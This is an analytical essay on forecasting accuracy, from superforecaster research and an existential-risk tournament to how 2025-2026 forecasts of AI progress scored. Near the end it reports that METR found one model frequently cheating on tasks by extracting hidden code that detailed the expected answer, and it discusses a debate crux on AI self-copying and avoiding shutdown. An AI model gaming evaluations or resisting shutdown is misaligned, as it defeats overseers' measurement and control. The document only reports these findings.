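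Forecasters can't gain this advantage just by making smaller revisions. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with revisions 30% smaller, the final forecasts scored up to 4% worse. Making the revisions 20% to 30% larger improved the scores by 0.3%, which suggests people were reacting slightly too little to new information. Yet most people's forecasts moved too much by Augenblick and Rabin's test, which compares how much a forecast moves with how much its uncertainty falls. Both can be true because someone can swing back and forth on weak evidence and still end up too far from the right answer.

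After joining their elite teams, superforecasters made 5.1 forecasts per question and changed them by 11 points on average. Among them, the link between frequent updating and accuracy was weaker and no longer statistically reliable. Going from one forecast to three may therefore help much more than going from five to seven. An AI analyst who already revises a timeline monthly might gain little by revising it weekly.

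### Base rates in written explanations

Forecasters' written explanations give some idea of how they reasoned, which their clicks and revisions don't show. The project asked trained forecasters to tag each explanation with the parts of the training they had used, and they tagged 69% of them. Kokotajlo reports that, in a 2016 analysis by Chang and colleagues, only the tag for "comparison classes", the advice to start from a base rate, was associated with significantly better accuracy. AI Impacts gives an average Brier score of 0.17 for forecasts with this tag and 0.26 for those with the next-best tag (0.085 and 0.13 when halved as above).

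These tags are self-reports, and questions with an obvious comparison class may be easier. The tag for reviewing past forecasts was associated with worse accuracy, possibly because people who had just made a mistake were more likely to use it. The comparison-class result still suggests that some of the most useful research was about the past. Forecasters looked up how often the United Nations Security Council had imposed arms embargoes and how much exchange rates usually moved, which they might not learn from a month of daily news.

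There is less evidence about counterarguments. Tetlock advises forecasters to argue against their own conclusions, and a superforecaster told Kokotajlo that superforecasters' forums now commonly appoint a "red team" to attack the consensus. This describes their practice but doesn't measure whether the red teams improve their forecasts.

Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the 2026 timelines update, thought comparison classes might not work for some questions about advanced AI, but he still recommended using them far more than people naturally would. One difficulty is choosing the class. The automation of AI research could be grouped with past inventions, labour market changes or computing trends, and each may have a different base rate.

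### Bias, information and noise

In *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021), Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues estimated how much of the superforecasters' advantage came from better information. They introduced their model with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. The scores in the table follow from the rules of the game.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
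|---|---|---|
| Sees neither toss | Always 25% | 0.188 |
| Sees the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Sees the first toss but thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time | 0% or 60% | 0.130 |
| Sees the first toss and mistakes an unrelated toss for the second | 0% or 100% | 0.250 |

Seeing the first toss provides information, so the forecasts vary with the outcomes. Misjudging the coin creates bias, a consistent lean in one direction. The unrelated toss creates noise, variation that has nothing to do with the outcome. The last forecaster has information about the first toss, but one irrelevant fact makes their forecasts worse than those of someone who has seen nothing.

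For real events, the model gives each event a hidden score, Z\*, which adds up all the relevant signals, including ones that have not appeared yet. The event happens if Z\* is above zero. Across events, Z\* follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, centred so that events happen as often as the base rate implies. From the signals they have seen, a forecaster forms an impression of the score, Z. The model then defines:

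bias = average of Z − average of Z\*

information = covariance of Z and Z\*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z\*

The covariance measures how closely the impression follows the true score. Information therefore runs from 0, for someone who knows nothing useful, to 1, for someone who knows everything. The model assumes that forecasters don't notice their own bias and noise, so they state the probability

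Φ(Z / √(1 − information))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If a forecaster's information is 0.36 and their impression is −0.8, they state Φ(−1), or 16%. If an irrelevant news story moves the impression to −0.4, they state Φ(−0.5), or 31%.

Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to the forecasts in place 30 days before each question's outcome. They then replaced one group's bias, information and noise with another group's, one at a time, and calculated how much the expected Brier score improved. Each improvement depends on the order of the replacements, so they averaged the improvements over all six possible orders. The table shows each improvement as a percentage of the weaker group's expected score.

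| Comparison | Less noise | Less bias | More information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, for people working alone | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| Training, for people in teams | 10.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 12.2% |
| Teams, for untrained people | 8.3% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 14.0% |
| Teams, for trained people | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 17.9% |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% | 33.3% |
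| Superforecasters against untrained individuals | 23.5% | 15.0% | 8.1% | 46.6% |

About 50% of the superforecasters' advantage comes from lower noise and about 30% from lower bias. Better information accounts for less than 20% of their advantage over untrained individuals and just under 20% of their advantage over trained teams. Lower noise also accounts for more than 80% of the benefit of training. In INSEAD Knowledge's *The Secret Ingredients of 'Superforecasting'*, Satopää gives a rule of thumb of 50% noise, 25% bias and 25% information, which overstates the role of information in most of these comparisons.

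Superforecasters were better informed than trained teams, with an estimated information level of 0.60 compared with 0.44. But their forecasts were also less noisy (0.28 compared with 0.65), and this difference was larger and had a greater effect on accuracy. On these figures, extra reading was probably not the main source of their skill.

Reading can help forecasters more than the information column shows, because some reading reduces noise. A forecaster who checks a surprising number against three independent sources may learn nothing new about the event but avoid a random error. The model counts irrelevant signals, inconsistent judgments, difficulty in turning a hunch into a number, and overconfidence as noise. If Oskamp's judges had been in the tournament, their rising confidence would have appeared mostly as extra noise. The same might be true of Slovic's handicappers, who became less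 consistent as they received more variables.

The model's split is approximate. Superforecasters' actual Brier score was 0.08 against 0.14 for trained teams, a bigger gap than the 33% the model predicts. The researchers are almost certain that superforecasters had less noise and more information than trained teams, but there is only a 73% chance that they were less biased. Some of the difference in noise comes from selection, since people with erratic forecasts would rarely have scored well enough to become superforecasters.

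Superforecasters' small revisions can reflect real information. AI Impacts reports that their accuracy fell when researchers rounded their forecasts to the nearest ten percentage points. If the finer differences had been random, rounding would hardly have affected accuracy.

### Did the reading cause the accuracy?

The project never assigned extra reading, so the people who followed the news most closely chose to, and they may also have been smarter, more motivated or more interested in politics. Mellers and colleagues point out that knowledgeable people might enjoy forecasting and so work harder at it, or that working harder might make people more knowledgeable.

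Intelligence explains little of the link between updating and accuracy. Updating correlated only 0.17 with the reasoning test, and it remained the strongest predictor of accuracy after Mellers and colleagues controlled for intelligence, knowledge, open-mindedness, training, teams and time spent. Motivation is harder to rule out because they did not measure it directly. But in both studies, frequent updaters did no better than others on their first forecasts. If they were simply more talented or careful, those forecasts should have been better too.

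The revisions themselves therefore probably improved accuracy, though forecasters may have made some of them because a deadline was approaching rather than because of news. Atanasov and colleagues found that frequent updating was associated with accuracy on both time-sensitive and other questions, so the passing of time is unlikely to explain the whole link.

The project assigned training and teams at random, so they provide better evidence about causes. An hour of training improved accuracy, but there was no sign that it helped people working alone find more useful information, since the model's estimate of their information level was 0.34 with or without training. Trained people also made revisions that were 12% smaller, and Atanasov and colleagues estimate that this accounted for 29% of the benefit of training, with a plausible range from 9% to 55%. That estimate is less certain than the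 effect of training itself because the project did not randomly assign the size of people's revisions.

Working in teams increased information from 0.21 to 0.32 among untrained people and from 0.31 to 0.45 among trained people. Seeing what teammates had found therefore seems to have helped, but in the model, better information accounts for only 14% to 21% of the teams' advantage. Team members also had to defend their forecasts to other people, which may have discouraged careless or extreme ones.

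### Analysts with classified material

Information does not seem to be the main source of accuracy, since access to classified reports did not give intelligence analysts a large advantage. INSEAD Knowledge says that teams of superforecasters beat them by about 30%, and the Association for Psychological Science makes a similar claim. Both claims go further than the original comparison, which was between the Good Judgment Project's combined forecast and a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies. Kokotajlo quotes a seminar remark that the project's lead was "25 or 30 percent".

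*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* disputes what this figure shows. The combined forecast came from a formula, All Surveys Logit, which drew on a selection of the project's volunteers, not only superforecasters. It gave more weight to people with better records, more expertise and better test results, then pushed the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%. The researchers chose this formula after seeing how several methods had performed. The best of several methods usually looks better on the questions used to choose it than on new ones, so the true lead may be smaller.

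According to the same seminar remark, superforecasters also beat the project's own public prediction market by about the same margin. If both figures are right, the public market and the analysts' market were about equally accurate, although only the analysts had access to secrets. The project's lead would then have come from choosing better forecasters, combining their forecasts better, or both. In a later review, Atanasov (2023) says that forecasters' skill may matter more than the method of combining their forecasts.

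This is still weak evidence that secret information is useless, because the analysts may have had less time or motivation to trade in their market than the volunteers had to forecast. Classified reports may also have added little to newspaper coverage on many questions, such as who would win Taiwan's presidential election.

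## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Superforecasters built their record on questions that mostly closed within a year. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked some of them to forecast events as distant as 2100 and to debate their answers with specialists. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and covered AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. One aim was to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, so the tournament also tested how spending months reading the other side's case affects a forecast.

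### Four months of argument

The tournament had 169 participants, probably 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives these two numbers the other way round, but also reports that 78 superforecasters answered a survey afterwards. That would be nearly all of 80, yet a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* puts the superforecasters' dropout rate at 19%. The experts' dropout rate was 51%, so those who stayed may have been unusually committed. Only 23 of the 59 experts who answered the survey specialised in AI.

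Participants began by forecasting alone. They then joined online teams made up of either superforecasters or experts, and later debated with the other group. Each team wrote a summary of its members' main arguments. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions.

The institute couldn't pay people in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for long-run questions it used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast. It also gave prizes for written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. These rewards gave everyone a reason to understand the other side, but predicting other people's forecasts is different from predicting events. The participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk.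 They may have been better informed, or low estimates may have been common and therefore easier to predict for people who shared them.

### The AGI forecasts

For one question, participants predicted when Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for writing about superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists. The table gives each group's median forecasts at the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release.

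| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Number of forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1.0% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 27–32 |
| All experts | 3.0% | 45.5% | 85.0% | 12–15 |
| AI experts only | 9.0% | 46.0% | 87.0% | 5 |

The groups nearly agreed about 2100 but were far apart on the earlier dates. They also forecast when a single AI system would pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. Nine AI experts gave a median of 2046 and a range from 2029 to 2100. Each group's range included the other's median, so neither was confident enough to rule out the other's estimate.

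*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views over months of debate. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that few of even the most active participants changed their minds.

Superforecasters moved closer to each other during the tournament, although the experts had not persuaded them. Between the start and the end, the standard deviation of superforecasters' answers fell by 38% on the four-test question and 42% on the Bostrom question. Among AI experts it rose by 35% and 207%, respectively, but there were so few experts that one person's change of mind could account for much of the increase.

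The wording of a question seems to have affected forecasts more than the debate did. In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave about a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. In the survey afterwards, the median chance of AGI by 2070 was only 13%. The survey used a stricter definition, which required cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world as deeply. But answers were inconsistent even within the survey. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least a 50% chance, while 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, a deadline only two years later.

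### The first 38 outcomes

By mid-2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 separate questions, by the Forecasting Research Institute's count. The institute published the scores that September. AI did much better than forecasters had expected in four cases. Three were the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (academic knowledge across many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to these outcomes.

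| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, and both groups would have scored better on all four questions by answering 50%. The median forecast date for an AI's first Olympiad gold was 2035 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts.

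The experts' forecasts assigned each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters' did. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, but only if the results are independent. All four reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress, so a single ratio of about three is a more sensible estimate of how strongly they favour the experts.

Even that may reflect optimism more than knowledge. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The AI and climate experts were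 different people, but both sets expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. If specialists tend to be optimistic about the technologies they study, their forecasts will look better when progress is fast than when it is slow.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Members of the public were much less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

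After months of research and argument, however, individual participants did not beat two simple rules on these questions. One rule assumed that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

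The institute also found that participants' near-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of each risk by 2100. This is weak evidence either way, because the accuracy scores came from a few dozen questions, only some of them about AI. A score based on AI alone would be more relevant, but it would depend heavily on one trend. Later scored forecasts of AI progress have the same problem.

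The next large set of outcomes, including the answer to the Bostrom question, is due in 2030. If Bostrom has affirmed by then that AGI exists, the result will favour the AI experts' 9% forecast over the superforecasters' 1% by nine to one. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one (99% against 91%), which is very little evidence that their forecast was better.

### Eight weeks with the other side

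Some critics thought the debate had been too shallow to change anyone's mind. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement described teams of about a dozen people, mostly behind anonymous usernames, and waits of more than a week for feedback. They also said written exchanges worked poorly for complicated subjects. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast. Critics also suspected that many of the superforecasters had barely encountered the arguments about AI risk before.

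In April and May 2023, before it published the tournament's results, the institute ran a smaller and more intensive project. It was an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 22 people spent eight weeks on whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

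The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had, in the tournament, given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers with knowledge of AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended many of them.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| People | 11 | 11 |
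| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median forecast, before → after | 0.10% → 0.12% | 25% → 20% |
| Average forecast, before → after | 0.54% → 0.46% | 28.4% → 23.8% |
| Raised or lowered their forecast | 5 raised, 4 lowered | 0 raised, 6 lowered |

The hours include reading, forecasting, online discussion and video calls. The sceptics had more to read, beginning with *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why AI might transform the world. They also questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other camp. The pair summarised each other's views and looked for events that might change their minds.

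The small convergence in the medians overstates how much people persuaded each other. The sceptics' median rose while their average fell, and they were almost evenly divided between raising and lowering their forecasts. Of the six concerned participants who lowered theirs, three said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, which they would probably have learned without the project. A fourth had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans arrived, a fifth had come to see an AI takeover as more likely relative to a catastrophe as defined, and the sixth gave no reason.

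Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the lack of movement. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked both camps for the best arguments on each side, their summaries of the opposing case closely matched what its supporters had written. Still, people may be able to list someone's arguments without seeing why that person finds them convincing. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said there was no evidence that people would have agreed after 1,000 hours, though nobody has tried it.

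Small changes in belief are also common when scientists with rival theories work together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of researchers who had worked with rivals reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. The researchers seldom abandoned their original theory.

### What the two camps disagreed about

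Participants and staff proposed about 250 "cruxes" (questions whose answers might change people's forecasts), and Rosenberg and colleagues collected forecasts on 33 of them. Most of the cruxes would be settled by 2030. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and what their forecast of catastrophe would be if it happened.

The best crux for bringing the camps together was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the typical pair of opponents, the expected effect of learning the answer was to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points. AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many of its abilities were weak cruxes, although people commonly discuss both.

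The camps also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's most informative questions were mostly about whether researchers could make AI systems reliably pursue the goals intended for them, while the sceptics' were mostly about new lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Each camp also expected to learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds. That is reasonable if the peers have seen something new, but a camp's members may all rely on the same few sources.

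Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both camps expected AI to surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics put the chance of a wider set of very bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population, at 30% over the next thousand years, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

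Rosenberg and colleagues identify four underlying disputes: how long AI will take to far exceed humans in every relevant field, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Anyone forecasting AI timelines must take a view on the first. Two people can agree that AI will match most human thinking this century and still differ by 400 years about when it will dominate.

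### Weak evidence or different starting views

Participants may have changed their forecasts so little because the evidence they shared was weak, or because they interpreted it through different prior views. Karger and colleagues favour a version of the second explanation, in which participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views because nobody would soon prove them wrong about distant events. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

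The extreme long-range forecasts are not strong evidence of bias. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is much more capable should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100. The worried forecasters also overestimated how worried other people were, which is stronger evidence of bias because it suggests they were used to being around people who shared their views.

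A wide gap can also persist between people who interpret evidence the same way. If they agree on its likelihood ratio, the ratio between their odds stays the same after they update. The table applies this to the two camps' initial medians.

| Likelihood ratio of shared evidence | Sceptic at 0.1% moves to | Concerned person at 25% moves to | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 0.1% | 25% | 25 points |
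| 10 in favour of catastrophe | 1.0% | 77% | 76 points |
| 1,000 in favour | 50% | 99.7% | 50 points |
| 10 against | 0.01% | 3.2% | 3 points |

Evidence that is a thousand times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't would still leave the two camps' forecasts further apart, in percentage points, than they were at the start. Evidence against a catastrophe would bring the forecasts together much faster, because the sceptics are already close to zero. So a failure to converge doesn't show that either camp read the evidence carelessly.

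This arithmetic explains why the camps stayed apart, but not why both moved so little. If both camps had seen strong evidence and interpreted it the same way, both would have moved a long way in the same direction. The sceptics were willing to move in principle, since Karger told Rodriguez that the METR finding would raise the sceptics' forecast from 0.1% to about 1%, but they gave that finding only about a 1% chance. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently expect to be at 1% soon, because the chance of a tenfold rise can be no more than one in ten.

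The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed about what counted as evidence. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted demonstrations, which hardly existed in 2023. They started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. So the same essay could be substantial evidence to one reader and almost none to another, even if both understood it perfectly.

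People new to the subject seem to change their estimates more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who attended an event at Harvard. Among those with little prior familiarity, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Among the few self-described experts, those who changed their estimates all lowered them. People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident in them (a correlation of 0.29), but the survey could not show whether the new estimates were better. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety arguments were also the least worried. Reading those arguments may have worried the others, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to read them.

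The sceptics' forecasts are hard to explain by familiarity alone. They read the strongest case the other side could assemble, could explain it accurately, and still ended with a median of 0.12%. Some had already spent months on the subject in the tournament, so the essays may have contained little new to them.

Weak evidence is probably the main reason people moved so little. Participants expected even the best crux that would resolve by 2030 to close only about a twentieth of the gap, and the clearest reason the concerned group gave for moving was new events in the world. Different prior views better explain why the camps remained so far apart, and they affected how much weight each camp gave to an argument. Biased reading may have further reduced movement and helped keep the camps apart, but they could have ended up almost where they started without it.

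## Forecasts of AI progress scored in 2025 and 2026

In the 2022 tournament, specialists underestimated progress on AI benchmarks less than superforecasters did, but everyone made those forecasts before ChatGPT came out. Several newer sets of forecasts come from people who were following AI closely at the time. Enough of their questions now have answers to test whether people who follow the evidence predict AI progress better.

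### Five benchmarks in 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast the year's AI progress. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, later reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 421 forecasters came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About 73% had some professional or academic experience with AI, though most of them had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

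| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

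The largest error was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Based on explanations from only a few dozen people, Epoch AI suspects that some forecasters focused on how hard the benchmark was instead of extrapolating existing trends. Many also expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a strong result on hacking tasks would attract scrutiny.

The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect because two errors cancelled out. While people were still answering, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% below the final score, and the median of those made after it was about 10% above. The news therefore seems to have cut the error by two thirds, although the people who answered later may have differed in other ways. The news was also slightly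 misleading, because OpenAI had measured o3's score internally and Epoch AI's own test later gave about 18.7%.

The Epoch AI researcher who wrote the review overreacted even though Epoch AI developed FrontierMath. In May 2025, the researcher predicted that the benchmark score would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year, and now attributes that prediction partly to reading too much into o3.

The medians also show little sign of resolution, meaning that they barely distinguished the benchmarks that would rise fastest from the others. They implied gains of between 27 and 38 points on the four benchmarks with percentage scores, with the smallest gain on Cybench. Cybench then rose by 47 points, almost as much as OSWorld, while SWE-bench Verified rose by only 26. Four benchmarks are too few to establish whether the forecasts lacked resolution, and SWE-bench Verified had the least room to rise.

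Some respondents also gave 80% ranges. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained the result, far better than people manage in most experiments. But the 684 ranges were for only five outcomes, and fewer than half of the respondents gave any.

The forecasters did worse on questions about AI's effects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% ranges contained that figure. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three, so the median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50%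 each time.

Nobody recorded how much each person read, but Epoch AI compared people by their timelines. Those who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 forecast the 2025 benchmark results slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

### Todd's ranking over 18 months

By October 2026, people who had expected fast progress looked more accurate. Todd compared forecasts from several groups with what had happened over the previous 18 months, and concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

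| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most people: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | Reached 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most people: 4% | 5.7% |
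| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused Todd of uncritically accepting AI companies' hype. Todd's forecasts on the first two questions were higher than average but still much too low. On three other questions, the results have so far stayed within Todd's ranges.

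Comparing central estimates with outcomes shows clearly which way forecasters erred, but it is less useful for ranking them because it ignores how uncertain they said they were. A Brier score would take that into account. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss after many of the results were in.

The timing of the review also biases it toward finding underestimates. Four of the five questions in the table ask about the end of 2026, and Todd was writing in October. A benchmark score that passes a forecast early shows that the forecast was too low, but no one can confirm that a forecast was too high until the deadline. For example, Todd's median for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which Todd thinks may turn out too high.

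Todd is also generous to company leaders. Todd thinks anyone who assumed that events the leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. But an event that takes 18 months instead of six has taken three times as long as predicted. A sceptic who expected it in 18 months and saw it in six would have been wrong by the same factor.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

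Many of these forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Todd joined in August 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the panel's AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers and economists every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the surveys can show how another year of evidence changes their views.

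In the first survey, in summer 2025, panellists estimated how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. In April and May 2026, 264 of the original experts and superforecasters answered again. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups.

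After nine months, about 74% of participants were within one level of their first answer, 15% had gone up by more than one level, and 11% had gone down by more than one. The same public news therefore led some people to raise their estimates a lot and others to cut them. Neither group's estimates can be scored before 2040.

The panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes 80% of the time, are easier to check. The best published figure was 1.5 hours when the spring survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

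The medians look like extrapolations of an old trend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the remaining 255 days implies a doubling about every 216 days. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically and about 135 days in 2025. Extrapolating at the faster rate gives 5.6 hours, close to Todd's six. Greenblatt's figures are for the 50% horizon, but according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the two trends are very similar.

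It is hard to say how far AI now exceeds the medians. By August METR had added no later model to its chart, and it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. Later that month, METR (2026) found that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's frequent cheating, such as extracting hidden code that detailed the expected answer. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

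Even METR's published time horizon is a rough estimate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for uncertain task lengths might raise 80% horizons by about 20%, though anything from no change to a 50% increase is hard to rule out. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

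People who care about different kinds of work can also disagree about whether the panel was too cautious. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an estimate, reconstructed from other benchmark scores, that the best 80% horizon had reached 26.7 hours by September, nearly eight times the median expert's forecast. But Naam also compares that estimate with data on real work inside two AI companies, where the equivalent horizons are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and about nine at Google. The forecasts may be far too low for tidy test problems and of little use for predicting progress on the messy projects that make up AI research.

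The panel's programming forecasts failed sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected a top score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But a reader pointed out in a comment that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Leading models had each solved one at the time of the survey. With so few problems, a forecaster could miss by 20 points if a model solved three more than expected.

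### A Millennium Prize problem

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the one on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

How good the 60% forecast was depends on the date it is scored against. For "by 2040", its Brier score is 0.16, better than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get. But if a problem still unsolved has the same chance of being solved in each of the 15 years, 60% by 2040 implies about a 6% chance in the first year. As a forecast for 2026, that 6% scores 0.88, close to the worst possible score of 1. Most panellists probably expected the yearly chance to rise over time, which would make the implied figure for 2026 even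 lower.

Other well-informed people did worse. Todd reports that over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. Todd put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027, and had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and original discoveries. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy". One correct prediction is weak evidence of skill, because so many people make predictions about AI that a few are bound to be right about almost any outcome.

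### Who reads about AI

People who think AI will soon transform the world have more reason to read about it than people who think it is a fad. When AI progress is fast, their forecasts will score better than others' even if the reading taught them nothing. AI Digest's respondents, for example, came through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and Epoch AI thinks they were more bullish about near-term progress than almost anyone else.

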